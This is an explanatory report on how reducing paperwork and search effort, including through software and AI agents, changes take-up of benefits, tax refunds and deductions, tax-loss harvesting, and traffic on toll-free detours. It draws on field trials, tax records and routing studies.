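| Finkelstein and Notowidigdo | Long application for food stamps | Older people due small payments, and needier people whom the letters did not move |
| Alatas and colleagues | Journey and queue to take a test | Better-off families, and about 40% of the very poorest |
| Dupas and colleagues | Redeeming a voucher | Households that would not have used the chlorine |
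| Deshpande and Li | Applying for disability benefits without a local office | People with little education or moderately severe conditions |
| Shepard and Wagner | Choosing a health plan | Young, healthy and poor people |

Most of the results in the table can be explained by the theory's condition that the burden be lighter for the needy relative to what they stand to gain. The better-off in Indonesia and the households in Kenya that would not have used the chlorine had almost nothing to gain, so a trivial chore put them off. In Pennsylvania, a single person due the $16 minimum faced the same forms as one due the $194 maximum. Disability benefits are different because the forms take skill, and the people who most need the money often have the least schooling. Agents would probably improve the sorting most in programmes like these, where they can fill in forms well enough to replace the clerks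 who used to help.

The theory fits Massachusetts less well. Picking a plan takes little skill, and the poor had at least as much reason as anyone to want free or cheap insurance. Many probably just did not respond, rather than deciding against it.

### Easier forms that changed little

Improving a form does not always bring in more claimants. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences and Code for America, a non-profit that builds software for public services, tested two changes to food-stamp applications.

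Applicants who earn an hourly wage may struggle with a form that requires a monthly income. Over seven weeks in 2023, Code for America showed 32,879 applicants one of three sets of options for reporting their pay, for example by the hour, by the year or from a payslip. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Providing applicants with different alternatives to reporting an hourly wage*, 66.2% of them submitted the application, and which set they saw made no meaningful difference. All three sets let people report an hourly wage or estimate their monthly income, so the trial compared only fairly easy versions of the question.

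The other change had more promise because it addressed missing documents. In a large southern state, these caused 57% of procedural denials (refusals for incomplete paperwork, whether or not the applicant was eligible), according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program denial rates with a text campaign*. Code for America built a tool that let people photograph documents with their phones and send them without a password. In late 2023 the researchers sent text reminders to 33,574 applicants, about half with a link to the tool.

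Nearly a third of the people who got the link used the tool. The Office of Evaluation Sciences found that the tool reduced denials for incomplete information from 21.1% to about 20%. Enrolment rose only from 43.3% to 43.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One explanation the office offers is that some of the people who had been giving up at this stage were ineligible and learned this from the tool. Applicants still had to complete an interview, and because of a technical fault, most got only two of the seven planned messages.

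These results suggest that an agent that does one step of an application well may achieve very little if the applicant is just as likely to get stuck at the next one.

### Protesting a property tax bill

Effort also protects tax revenue. American counties tax homes according to an official estimate of their value, and in Texas owners can protest for free if they think the estimate is too high. In 2020, about 17% of households in Dallas County protested, half of them through a hired professional. About 70% of protests succeeded, and the average saving was $485 in the first year. The protest rate was 42% for homes worth more than $500,000 and 8.9% for homes worth less than $100,000.

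Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, tested whether the difficulty of filing explained why so few protested. They sent letters to 50,394 of the 78,462 households that had not yet protested that year, directing them to a website with step-by-step instructions. Some letters also included evidence, the hardest part of a protest. The researchers' algorithm found a similar home nearby that had recently sold for 5% to 20% less than the official value of the recipient's home. These letters included an argument based on that sale and a sample note that the owner could copy onto the form.

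Among households that received no letter, 8.7% protested. The basic letter raised this rate by 1.8 percentage points, and the letter with evidence raised it by 3.5 points. The extra protests succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the others, so these owners had not been held back by weak cases.

The researchers also estimated the effort of protesting in dollars. Texas limits how fast the taxable value of a person's main home can rise. Once the official value is above that limit, lowering it a little saves the owner nothing. By comparing owners on either side of the limit, they found that a further $100 of savings makes an owner 2.14 percentage points more likely to protest. The letter with evidence raised protests by 4.98 points among the households that received and read it, the same effect as an extra $232 of savings. They treat $232 as a minimum estimate of the effort, because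 owners who got the letter still had to file the protest themselves.

Owners also misjudge what they stand to gain. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) ran another trial, reported in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down*, in which they told some homeowners how often the richest 1% appeal. Those homeowners came to think the system less fair but did not appeal any more often. By contrast, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, people who learned that appeals saved more than they had expected, about $300 on average, became about 9% more likely to file.

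Minority homeowners in the United States pay a disproportionate share of property tax but are less likely to appeal. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) found that lack of information and the expectation of discrimination both contribute to this gap in Indiana. An AI agent can supply the information, but owners who expect assessors to treat them unfairly may still think an appeal is pointless.

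### A chatbot for homeowners

In May 2026, some of the same economists returned to Dallas County to test an AI assistant. *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz 2026) describes their plan to mail postcards to 45,200 households. Each postcard carried the address of a website, and households were randomly assigned to see it with or without a chatbot. Both versions gave owners information about their own home, along with instructions and evidence for an appeal, so the trial measured the effect of adding a chatbot to a website that already offered this help.

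The final sample in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) was 645 households, about one for every 70 postcards. Of the households with access to the chatbot, 78% started a conversation with it, and 50.5% filed an appeal without a hired professional, compared with 41.4% of households without access.

People who had the chatbot spent longer on the website, 17.3 minutes compared with 12.1 minutes for the others (Holz et al.). The chatbot seems mainly to have helped them decide, for instance by explaining which nearby sales best supported their case. They were also more likely to upload their own evidence. The chatbot reduced their uncertainty about whether they had a good argument, which a shorter form would not have done.

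The gain was smaller among minority owners and among owners with less education or cheaper homes. The sample was too small to establish each difference individually, but all were in the same direction. If they are real, free access is not enough to spread the benefits of AI evenly.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 1 to 17 percentage points. The chatbot had a larger effect in percentage points than the 2020 letter with evidence, but the letter went to ordinary homeowners, few of whom would have protested without it. Relative to what people did without the help, the letter raised protests by more than half and the chatbot raised appeals by about a fifth. The chatbot trial may understate AI's effect, because some households without the chatbot probably used AI too. In a survey of Texas homeowners who had appealed by themselves, 40% had already used a general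 tool such as ChatGPT.

### From modest help to almost no effort

These trials left most of the effort in place. Even when the charity's staff filled in the forms, 82% of the older Pennsylvanians did not enrol. Half of the Dallas owners with a chatbot did not appeal, though they had been interested enough to visit the website. Dallas owners had to submit the appeal themselves, whereas an AI agent could file it after a single instruction.

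The last bit of effort may matter more than all the effort before it, and agents could remove it, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate in a straight line from the effects of letters and helplines. In Massachusetts, people the state assigned to a plan had joined without doing anything, and adding one step cut enrolment by a third. In Indonesia, having to apply mattered a great deal, and the length of the journey mattered much less.

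The trials are also weak evidence about strain on offices. People with and without help apply to the same office, so if extra applications slow it down, both groups wait longer and the comparison between them does not change. The added volume was small as well. The Pennsylvania trial generated roughly 2,400 extra applications in nine months, spread across most of the state. The Dallas letters of 2020 added roughly 1,300 protests in a county where homeowners file about 70,000 a year. If every household there protested, the county would have to handle about six times as many as now. Only the study of office closures found serious crowding, and crowding was the main problem there.

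Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report that the charity's staff also asked callers about their circumstances and told them whether they were likely to qualify, and that many callers then did not apply. Software might not screen people in this way. Processing an application costs the state about $134 a year, by the estimate they use. They found that the food stamps people gained were worth far more than this, but they warn that a scheme that produced many applications and few awards would fail a simple cost-benefit test. An agent that applies for everything on the off chance would produce that result.

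Officials also kept their rules and budgets the same throughout these trials. Dallas assessors had no reason to treat protests prompted by a researcher's letter differently, but they might well demand better evidence if most protests included a well-chosen comparison.

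## Tax records before and after software did the work

Tax returns cover millions of people and companies over decades, including the years when software took over much of the paperwork, whereas trials run for months and reach thousands of people. Economists have used American returns to work out how much money taxpayers gave up when claiming it took a lot of work, and what changed when claiming became easier.

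### Refunds that companies did not claim

A company that makes a loss can usually deduct it from profits in other years. Until a 2017 tax reform, American companies could often choose between a carryback, which deducted the loss from past profits and brought an immediate refund of tax already paid, and a carryforward, which deducted it from future profits. At a 35% tax rate, carrying back a $100 loss is worth $35. If the company instead carries the loss forward and has to wait two years for a profit large enough to use it, the saving is worth only about $30.60 today, at an interest rate of 7%.

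Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, examined 1.2 million cases between 1998 and 2011 in which a company could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Companies claimed the refund in only 37% of these cases and collected $187 billion of the $357 billion available. The typical company in these cases had sales of about $1.5 million and was due about $5,700.

To claim a refund, a company had to file a form that more or less recalculated its past tax returns. Zwick estimated the cost by multiplying the hours this took by an hourly rate. Tax preparers who served small and medium-sized companies said it took about two extra hours, while the tax authority estimated 16.5. Hourly rates ranged from $20, the pay of a preparer in the lower part of the market, to $180, the average that accountants billed. The total was therefore between about $40 and $3,000, less than most of the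 refunds. Small and medium-sized companies still left about half of the refunds above $10,000 unclaimed.

Some companies may have had good reason to save their losses for later years, for instance if they expected a higher tax rate. Zwick followed companies that made losses between 1998 and 2002 for ten years and found that, for 79% of them, the immediate refund was worth more than waiting. Companies that did not claim the refund had used only about half of their loss after two years and three-quarters after six, because many failed or were slow to return to profit. So companies received part of the uncollected $170 billion later and never received the rest.

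Many companies probably did not know they had a choice. A company could give up the refund by ticking a box on its return, but only 30% of those that did not claim had ticked it. And 38% did not add the loss to their record of losses for future use.

Whether a company claimed the refund also depended on who did its taxes. Zwick compared 62,431 companies before and after they changed preparer. A certified public accountant was 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund than an unlicensed preparer. The results were similar when the old preparer had died or moved away, so they do not just reflect better-run companies choosing better accountants. Preparers charged by the hour or by the form, and federal rules barred them from taking a share of the refund, so they had little to gain from pressing a client to claim. Their software did not fully automate the claim.

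An AI agent could do this work well, because the figures are all in returns the company has already filed. It would help the largest companies less. They did not claim 43% of the refunds worth claiming, compared with about 25% for companies near the ninetieth percentile of size. Some of the largest paid the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that can reduce the value of a refund, and others feared that a claim would lead to a costly audit. An agent can do the calculation, but it cannot remove the risk of an audit.

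The unclaimed refunds also weakened economic policy. Congress twice extended the period over which companies could carry losses back, from two years to five, to get cash to them in a recession. In 2008 and 2009, companies could have claimed $124 billion in refunds but claimed only $68 billion. If claiming had taken no effort, the stimulus would have been much stronger, and the government would have had to find another $56 billion in two years.

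### Deductions that households did not list

American households can reduce their taxable income by a fixed amount, the standard deduction, or by the total of certain expenses, such as mortgage interest and gifts to charity. Listing the expenses, called itemizing, requires collecting receipts and filling in another form. Itemizing saves a household tax when its expenses exceed the standard deduction. If they exceed it by $2,000 and the household's tax rate is 25%, itemizing saves $500. A household that still takes the standard deduction appears to value avoiding the paperwork at $500 or more.

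Benzarti (2020), in *How Taxing Is Tax Filing?*, used this reasoning to estimate the burden from tax returns. In an early version of the study, the burden of itemizing averaged $644, as unpleasant as 19 hours of work. It rose with income, as expected if better-paid people value their time more. Benzarti's estimates are much larger than earlier ones based on surveys. According to NBER's *Some Taxpayers Forgo Benefits of Itemizing Due to Filing Costs* (2017), extending them to all the forms in a federal return implies that filing taxes may cost Americans more than 1% of GDP.

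Like the models of benefit claims, this method assumes that people know what they are giving up. The company refunds give reason to doubt that, since few small firms would knowingly give up $10,000 to save a few hours of an accountant's time. If some households also overlook savings, $644 overstates how much they dislike the paperwork, and an agent would recover those savings only if it looked for them without being asked.

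### What happened when filing went electronic

The US tax authority began accepting electronic returns in 1986. Most states have their own income tax, however, and at first their residents still had to file state returns on paper. States began accepting electronic returns at different times, from Minnesota in 1989 to Vermont and Hawaii in 2001. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches (2007), in *Electronic filing, tax preparers and participation in the Earned Income Tax Credit*, used these dates as a natural experiment to study the tax credit for low earners.

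After a state made the change, the share of its taxpayers filing federal returns electronically rose by about one percentage point more than it otherwise would have, and the share claiming the credit rose by about 0.8 points. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches calculate that new claimants of the credit made up 79% of the additional electronic filers. These figures cover people with incomes of roughly $10,000 to $30,000. The estimates are imprecise, and among the 26 states with the longest records before and after the change, the increase in claims could be due to chance.

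A comparison with telephone filing strengthens the result. Several states also let people file simple returns by phone, but nobody could claim the credit that way. Telephone filing raised the number of electronic returns but had no measurable effect on claims for the credit.

Low earners could already claim the credit before the paper form was dropped, and Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches think tax preparers explain why dropping the form mattered so much. Few people could file online from home in the 1990s, so nearly everyone who filed electronically did so through a paid preparer. Preparers also sold loans against the coming refund, and electronic filing made these loans safer and quicker to arrange. Such products later brought in nearly 30% of revenue at Jackson Hewitt, the second-largest preparer. Once a customer's whole return could be filed electronically, preparers had more reason to look for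 low earners who would not otherwise have filed. By 1999 almost half of the money paid out through the credit went to people who had taken out one of these loans, so the preparers kept part of what the new claimants gained.

If this explanation is right, the technology raised take-up mainly by making it profitable for intermediaries to find claimants. The study could not separate this from other explanations, such as less effort for filers or better information about the credit. But there is also evidence that getting people to file is enough to raise take-up. *Tax Filing and Take-Up* reports a large field experiment in which letters from the tax authority about free help with tax returns slightly increased the number of people who filed, and many of the new filers claimed the credit.

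### Lawful claims and false ones

Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches counted claims but could not check whether the claimants were eligible, and many people who claim this credit are not. According to the US Treasury, between 23% and 32% of the money claimed each year from 2006 to 2022 was claimed in error. If the new claims of the 1990s were similar to the rest, about a quarter of the money paid on them should not have been paid. The share may have been higher, since preparers who sell loans against refunds earn more when the refund is larger.

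Most errors involve children. A child usually has to live with the claimant for more than half the year, and families with separated parents or shared homes often get this wrong. In one audit study that Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches cite, errors involving children accounted for almost 70% of the excess money, and the auditors thought about half of all errors were unintentional.

Company refunds are much harder to claim falsely, because the amount depends on tax the company has already paid and the tax authority reviews the claim. Zwick's computer estimates of what companies were due closely matched what the claimants received. When an agent makes these refunds easier to claim, nearly all of the extra claims should be lawful. When a claim depends on where a child slept, an agent has to rely on what its user tells it. It could prevent some honest mistakes by asking the right questions, but it would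 also make a false claim as easy to file as a true one.

### Selling at a loss on purpose

Software has also made it easier to reduce tax on investments. In the United States, investors pay tax on the profit from an investment when they sell it, and can subtract losses on other sales. In tax-loss harvesting, an investor sells something that has fallen in value so they can subtract the loss, and buys something similar to replace it.

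Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into fund A, which holds shares in large American companies, and the investment falls to $8,000. That year the investor also makes a $2,000 profit selling shares held for a few months. Such short-term gains are taxed like wages, in this case at 35%.

1. The investor sells fund A for $8,000 and records a loss of $2,000.
2. On the same day, the investor puts the $8,000 into fund B, which follows a different index of large American companies and will rise and fall much as fund A does.
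3. The $2,000 loss cancels the $2,000 profit, which saves $700 in tax.
4. Two years later both funds have risen by a quarter. The investor sells fund B for $10,000, a gain of $2,000 that is taxed at the lower long-term rate, here 15%.

| | Keeps fund A | Switches to fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the short-term profit this year | $700 | $0 |
| Tax on the sale two years later | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $700 | $300 |

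The investor ends up $400 better off at the same risk, and can use the $700 for two years. If the two tax rates were the same, the investor would only postpone the tax, which is like getting an interest-free loan from the government. Investors with more losses than gains can deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income each year and carry the rest into later years.

The wash-sale rule is meant to stop people from claiming losses on investments they never really gave up. If an investor sells a security at a loss and buys the same one, or a "substantially identical" one, within 30 days before or after the sale, the loss is added to the cost of the new purchase, and the investor can use it only after selling that purchase. An investor who sold fund A and bought it back the next day would therefore save no tax this year. Fund B avoids the rule because it follows a different index, although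 it leaves the investor in almost the same position. Anyone can use this loophole because the market has many similar funds. Schizer's hedge-fund investors had no such option because no dealer could sell them the substitute they needed.

### From a service for the rich to a standard feature

Someone carrying out the strategy by hand has to constantly watch the price of every holding, compare it with what the investor paid on each date, choose a substitute and make sure that no other account buys the original within the 30 days. The work is much the same for a small portfolio as for a large one, but the saving grows with the amount invested.

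Wealthfront, an American company whose software manages investments for a yearly fee of 0.25%, does all of this automatically. Over the past five years, it has harvested losses equal to about 3% of the portfolio's value a year in its most popular type of portfolio. For an investor who saves 30 cents of tax on each dollar of loss, that is worth about $180 a year on $20,000 and $18,000 a year on $2 million. An adviser could always make a living from the larger account, but the smaller one is worthwhile only with software.

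Wealthfront had more than 1.3 million clients in July 2025, according to Renaissance Capital (2025), though over half of their money there was in cash. The company estimates that harvesting losses saved its clients $161 million in tax in 2025 and $1.25 billion since it introduced the service. Software can also act faster than people. When markets fell after the American tariff announcement of April 2025, Wealthfront's software harvested $100 million of losses in three days.

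Automation has also spread a more powerful version of tax-loss harvesting, direct indexing, in which the investor owns the individual shares in an index instead of a fund. Some shares fall even when the index rises, so there is almost always something to sell at a loss. The S&P 500 rose by nearly 18% in 2025, yet Aperio, a direct-indexing business owned by BlackRock, harvested about $3 billion of losses for its clients that year, according to Branch (2026), *Harvesting Losses in a Strong Market*.

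Assets in direct indexing totaled $864.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to Cerulli's *Direct Indexing Assets Close Year-End 2024 at $864.3 Billion* (2025), and $1.2 trillion a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Why direct indexing stopped being optional*. In the InvestmentNews article, Ken Lassner of Northern Trust, an asset manager that sells the service, attributes its spread to technology that allowed much smaller minimum investments. Direct indexing still mainly serves people with high tax rates and large gains to offset. Smaller savers are more likely to hold funds, which Wealthfront uses in its ordinary portfolios.

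How much this costs the government is unclear. Wealthfront's estimate assumes that clients have enough gains to use every loss, and leaves out the extra tax they will owe when they sell the replacements. Lassner estimates that direct indexing adds 1% to 2% a year to investors' after-tax returns. On $1.2 trillion that would be $12 billion to $24 billion a year, but the estimate comes from a seller, and part of that amount is tax that investors will pay later.

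Opportunities to harvest losses also run out as markets rise. Wealthfront clients who joined in 2025 harvested losses worth 7.86% of their portfolios that year, while those who had joined in 2013 harvested only 0.41%. Most of the 2013 clients' investments were worth far more than they had paid, so they had little left to sell at a loss. Investors can create new opportunities by adding money or by giving their most profitable shares to charity, in which case nobody pays tax on the gain.

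A saver with no gains can use harvested losses to reduce taxable income by no more than $3,000 a year, whether a person or a program makes the trades. The wash-sale rule has become a weaker limit, because it relied partly on the risk and trouble of finding a substitute investment. Wealthfront's software chooses substitutes in advance, and the company reports that wash sales affect less than 0.01% of the money it trades on an average day.

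### From a tax return to food stamps

Tax software holds much of the information that benefit programmes ask for, so it could in principle apply for them too. In early 2015 Intuit tried this with a feature called Benefit Assist, which used customers' tax data to send applications for food stamps. Intuit later shut it down.

A tax return is a poor starting point for a food-stamp application. It covers the previous calendar year, while food stamps depend mainly on current monthly income. Someone who lost a job in January would appear to earn too much to qualify, and someone who found a job that month would appear poor enough. A tax return also lists a taxpayer and dependants, whereas food-stamp rules define a household as people who buy and cook their food together. The applicant still has to supply documents and complete an interview.

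Even an incomplete application creates work for the agency. Under federal rules, a name, an address and a signature are enough to start the process, and the agency normally has 30 days to decide. Software that turns millions of tax returns into applications can therefore create a lot of work for officials, even if few applicants finish the process.

### AI in the 2026 filing season

By the 2026 filing season, the makers of the leading American tax programs had built AI assistants into their products, and taxpayers could also ask a general chatbot. The potential audience is large. The Tax Policy Center's *We Don’t Know How Many People File Their Taxes For Free* counts 61.7 million returns that people prepared themselves with commercial software, outside the government's free-filing partnership with software companies.

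The effect on refunds and revenue is not yet known, and tax records alone are not enough to measure it. Federal returns identify paid preparers, which allowed Zwick to compare them, but have no box for help from AI. Changes in the average refund are no guide either, because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 altered several deductions and credits for the same returns. A tax-software company could compare customers who used its assistant with similar customers who did not, but those who ask for help may well have more complicated taxes. A random trial, like the one with the Dallas chatbot, would avoid that problem.

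The government no longer offers its own tax software to compare with the commercial programs. Its free Direct File service handled about 140,000 returns in its 2024 pilot but was not available in 2026.

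## Routing apps, tolls and fares

A shortcut saves less time as more drivers take it, whereas a tax saving does not shrink when other taxpayers claim it. A driver who leaves a jammed highway for a side street saves time only while most other drivers stay on the highway. Since the early 2010s, apps such as Google Maps and Waze have shown millions of drivers the same side streets, so roads provide more than a decade of evidence on what happens when software makes it easy for almost everyone to find a workaround.

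### What planners assumed about drivers

Planners used to steer traffic mainly with direction signs. Drivers from elsewhere followed the signs along the main roads because they knew no others, so few towns needed a law against through traffic. Engineers designed the back streets for the few remaining cars. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, reports that American engineers expect a local street to carry fewer than 700 vehicles a day in a city and fewer than 400 in the countryside.

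A routing app estimates the current travel time on each stretch of road and recommends the quickest route to a driver. It doesn't account for the delay that driver will cause to others. Cabannes points out that it also doesn't account for how many cars a day planners meant a street to carry. A residential street can take 700 cars in an hour or two, so the app treats it as spare capacity until it is full. The town then pays for the damage, because American towns repair their own streets, while states maintain the highways and collect most of the fuel tax and tolls.

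Apps can also avoid toll roads if the driver asks. The driver still has to judge whether the detour is worth it. An AI agent that knew the driver's schedule and budget could make that judgment for every trip.

### A toll with a free road beside it

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to the same city each morning. A toll road costs $6 and takes 20 minutes. A free road through a town takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Drivers value their time at $20 an hour, so they would drive up to 18 minutes longer to avoid the toll.

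If only 300 drivers look for the free road, it takes them 26 minutes. That is 6 minutes longer than the toll road, but they avoid a toll worth 18 minutes of their time, so each gains the equivalent of 12 minutes, or $4. If everyone looks, drivers keep switching until 900 of them are on the free road, which then takes 38 minutes and is no better than paying the toll.

| Drivers who look | Cars through the town | Time on the free road | Saving for each driver who takes it | Toll revenue |
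|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 minutes | – | $6,000 |
| 300 | 300 | 26 minutes | $4 | $4,200 |
| 600 | 600 | 32 minutes | $2 | $2,400 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 38 minutes | $0 | $600 |

When everyone looks, the 900 drivers spend an extra 270 hours in the town, worth $5,400, and the other 100 pay $600 in tolls. The total is $6,000, exactly what all the drivers would have paid if the free road had not existed. But nine-tenths of it is wasted time instead of toll revenue, and the town has three times as much traffic as when 300 drivers looked. The toll depends heavily on friction, because perfect knowledge would destroy most of its revenue.

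Cutting the toll helps the operator only a little. If everyone looks, the most profitable toll is about $3.33. Half of the drivers would pay it, and it would raise less than $1,700.

The result also depends on the app's goal. An app designed to maximise drivers' combined savings would send only 450 through the town, saving each of them $3, while one designed to minimise total travel time would send nobody through it.

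### Simulations of app use

Traffic engineers say that roads are in equilibrium when no driver acting alone can do better by switching routes, as when 900 drivers use the free road. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have simulated how apps move traffic towards this state.

Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, modelled Los Angeles traffic with app users, who took the quickest route, and other drivers, who knew little about the smaller roads. According to an extract in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), total miles driven fell as app use grew, but many more drivers spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on small roads. These roads had carried so little traffic that a modest shift from the highways congested them.

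A shortcut may stop saving time even when few drivers use apps. Cabannes simulated a highway with two side roads, where 20,000 vehicles an hour wanted to travel but the highway could carry only 6,000. Drivers without an app stayed on the highway. Once 18% of drivers had an app, all three routes took the same time. For one busy trip across Los Angeles, a shortcut stayed faster until 35% of drivers used apps. In the toll example the figure was 90%, because the town's road filled slowly and the toll was high.

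Cabannes also simulated individual cars on the I-210 highway corridor near Pasadena. When more than about 30% of drivers on one route had a routing app, its advice became less accurate because it sent many of them to an empty road that was full by the time they arrived.

### Whether apps help or hurt

The Berkeley models predict that apps will bring traffic closer to equilibrium, but equilibrium can be better or worse than what came before. Cabannes shows this with an imaginary network where 100 cars drive from A to D. They can go through B or through C, and a short link joins B to C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are quick but slow down as cars join them. The roads from A to C and from B to D are slower but never clog.

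In one version, drivers without an app know only the route that uses both quick roads and the link. They all crowd onto it, and by Cabannes's formulas the trip takes 4.25 units of time. When apps show some of them the slower roads, everyone's trip time falls to 3.75.

In the other version, drivers without an app do not know about the link. They split evenly between the two remaining routes, and their trips take 3.5 units. The first driver with an app uses the link and takes 3.25, so others have reason to get an app. Once half of the drivers have apps, everyone's trip takes 3.75, which is longer than before anyone had an app.

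The roads and the final result are the same in both versions. Apps helped when drivers had been crowding onto one route and hurt when drivers had already been spread out.

Other simulations seem to contradict Berkeley's. In *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2024) fed routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, TomTom and Mapbox into simulations of Milan, Rome and Florence. When every driver followed an app, traffic used 4% to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did, whereas in the Berkeley models it spread out. The results may differ because Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that drivers without an app took slightly imperfect versions of the fastest route, so their traffic was already fairly varied.

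In simulations, the effect of navigation apps on carbon emissions at busy times varied by city. In Florence, emissions fell by about 27% when 70% to 80% of drivers used an app, but the benefit shrank at higher levels of use. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% even when everyone used them. In Rome, the best reduction averaged about 3%, and with heavy use of Bing Maps, emissions were up to 9% higher than with no app at all. The simulations probably overstate crowding, because the apps relied on past traffic and could not respond to the jams they caused.

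Another simulation, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), found that traffic flowed better when 30% to 60% of drivers followed live directions.

### Measurements on real roads

Traffic records from the I-210 fit the Berkeley predictions. Cabannes compared the highway with four parallel routes that Google Maps often suggested. On 10 March 2014, the highway was faster until about 4 pm, and for the next hour all five routes took almost the same time. Between 2014 and 2015, the evening trip on the side routes came to take about 20% longer, or roughly five minutes more. Traffic leaving the highway at one exit that apps suggested tripled between 2013 and 2017.

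Traffic on the highway did not speed up. Cabannes suggests that new drivers may have taken the space, or that too few had left to make a difference. The extra traffic at the exits cannot all be attributed to apps, because road sensors count cars without recording where they are going. A study in Fremont, near Silicon Valley, used better data that followed individual vehicles. It found that 10% of the afternoon rush-hour traffic that belonged on the highway was using two local roads instead.

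### Leonia

Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people, lies a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had used the town as a detour for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), but the police chief, Tom Rowe, blamed apps for sending thousands of cars a day through it. In January 2018 the town closed 60 side streets to outsiders during rush hours, with fines of $200, but kept three main roads open.

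Leonia's mayor, Judah Zeigler, said in CBS News' *Leonia's Traffic Ban Faces Backlash From Businesses* that the ban was mainly meant to stop apps from recommending the town's streets, so a few violators would not matter. The Butler Eagle reported that Waze changed its map to show the closures. The town's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that the town had never enforced the ban. Leonia had only 18 police officers, but it could hope to turn away thousands of drivers by getting a few companies to edit their maps.

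In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), the judge struck down the rule because some of the closed streets met a state road and the town had not obtained the state approval it needed. The court also ordered Leonia to tell the apps that the streets were open. The town passed new versions, which the state's transport commissioner rejected in 2020. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

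The evidence that apps caused Leonia's traffic is weaker than the case's fame suggests. Cabannes cites the mayor's figure that traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day between 2014 and 2017. But Fort Lee Road was one of the main roads that the town kept open, so the figure does not measure traffic on the side streets. The state, using its own counts, did not attribute the town's rush-hour traffic to drivers cutting through from the highways to the bridge. The cause remains disputed, because the state had long opposed such street closures and Leonia submitted its own counts.

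### Directions for the good of all drivers

Alexandre Bayen, who directed Berkeley's transport institute, warned in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that the problem would get much worse. He and Cabannes later worked with Google on an experiment to test whether the same apps could reduce congestion. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Cities*.

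The researchers chose about 100 regularly congested stretches of road in each of ten large American cities. For six months they switched between the normal version of Google Maps and one that treated those stretches as slower than they were. On days with the altered version, the app sent drivers around the congestion if another route on similar roads took about as long. Changing the directions for a whole city at once, rather than for a random selection of drivers, let the researchers measure the effect on all traffic.

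Directions changed for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel use there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. Drivers who did not use Google Maps benefited too.

These gains are small, but almost nobody had to give anything up for them. The experiment did not send drivers on much longer trips to benefit others, though larger gains might require that. Because the experiment switched back and forth from day to day, it also could not show whether faster roads would eventually attract more drivers. Google can coordinate these trips only because it directs so many of them.

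AI agents from different companies would have no such coordinator. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If the agents split evenly, the trip took 60 minutes. When they received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded, they averaged 64 minutes. When the tip came with a warning that many drivers would probably follow it, nearly all the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a typical split of 47 to 3, any one agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

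This went on for 100 rounds, even though the agents saw that their own trips were slow. Models from Anthropic and Google shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road. The OpenAI model did not get stuck either when it was allowed to reason first. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

People who shared the roads with agents learned to take the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people. Anyone relying on one of those agents would have done better choosing a road themselves.

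### New York's tunnels and free bridges

New York had a real version of the toll example for decades. Drivers from Queens could reach Midtown Manhattan through a tunnel that cost $6.94 each way in 2023, or over the free Queensboro Bridge. Komanoff (2023) estimated in *Toll Shoppers to MTA* that 80,000 vehicles a day made this trip and that 45% of them used the bridge. Many of the drivers who chose the bridge left the highway and took local streets in Queens to reach it.

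The city was then planning to charge vehicles for entering the busiest part of Manhattan, whichever crossing they used. Komanoff, who supported the charge, calculated that about 5,500 fewer vehicles a day would take the bridge to save money if drivers could subtract the tunnel toll from the charge, and about 2,500 more would if drivers had to pay both in full. When the charge began in January 2025, drivers could subtract only part of the tunnel toll.

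In January and February 2025, weekday truck traffic in the two tolled tunnels from Queens and Brooklyn was 14% lower than in the same weeks of 2024, down from 904 to 781 trucks a day, according to an analysis by Hunter College students published by Roosevelt House, the college's policy institute. Some trucks probably moved to the free bridges, which the data did not cover, and some firms may have combined loads into fewer trips.

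Drivers may not have switched to the free bridge in large numbers. The MTA, the agency that runs the charge, reports that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year and that rush-hour traffic became 29% faster on the Queensboro Bridge and 18% faster in the Queens tunnel. If many drivers had switched to the bridge to avoid the tunnel toll, they would probably have slowed it down. This is only indirect evidence, since speeds also depend on traffic lights and the streets at each end.

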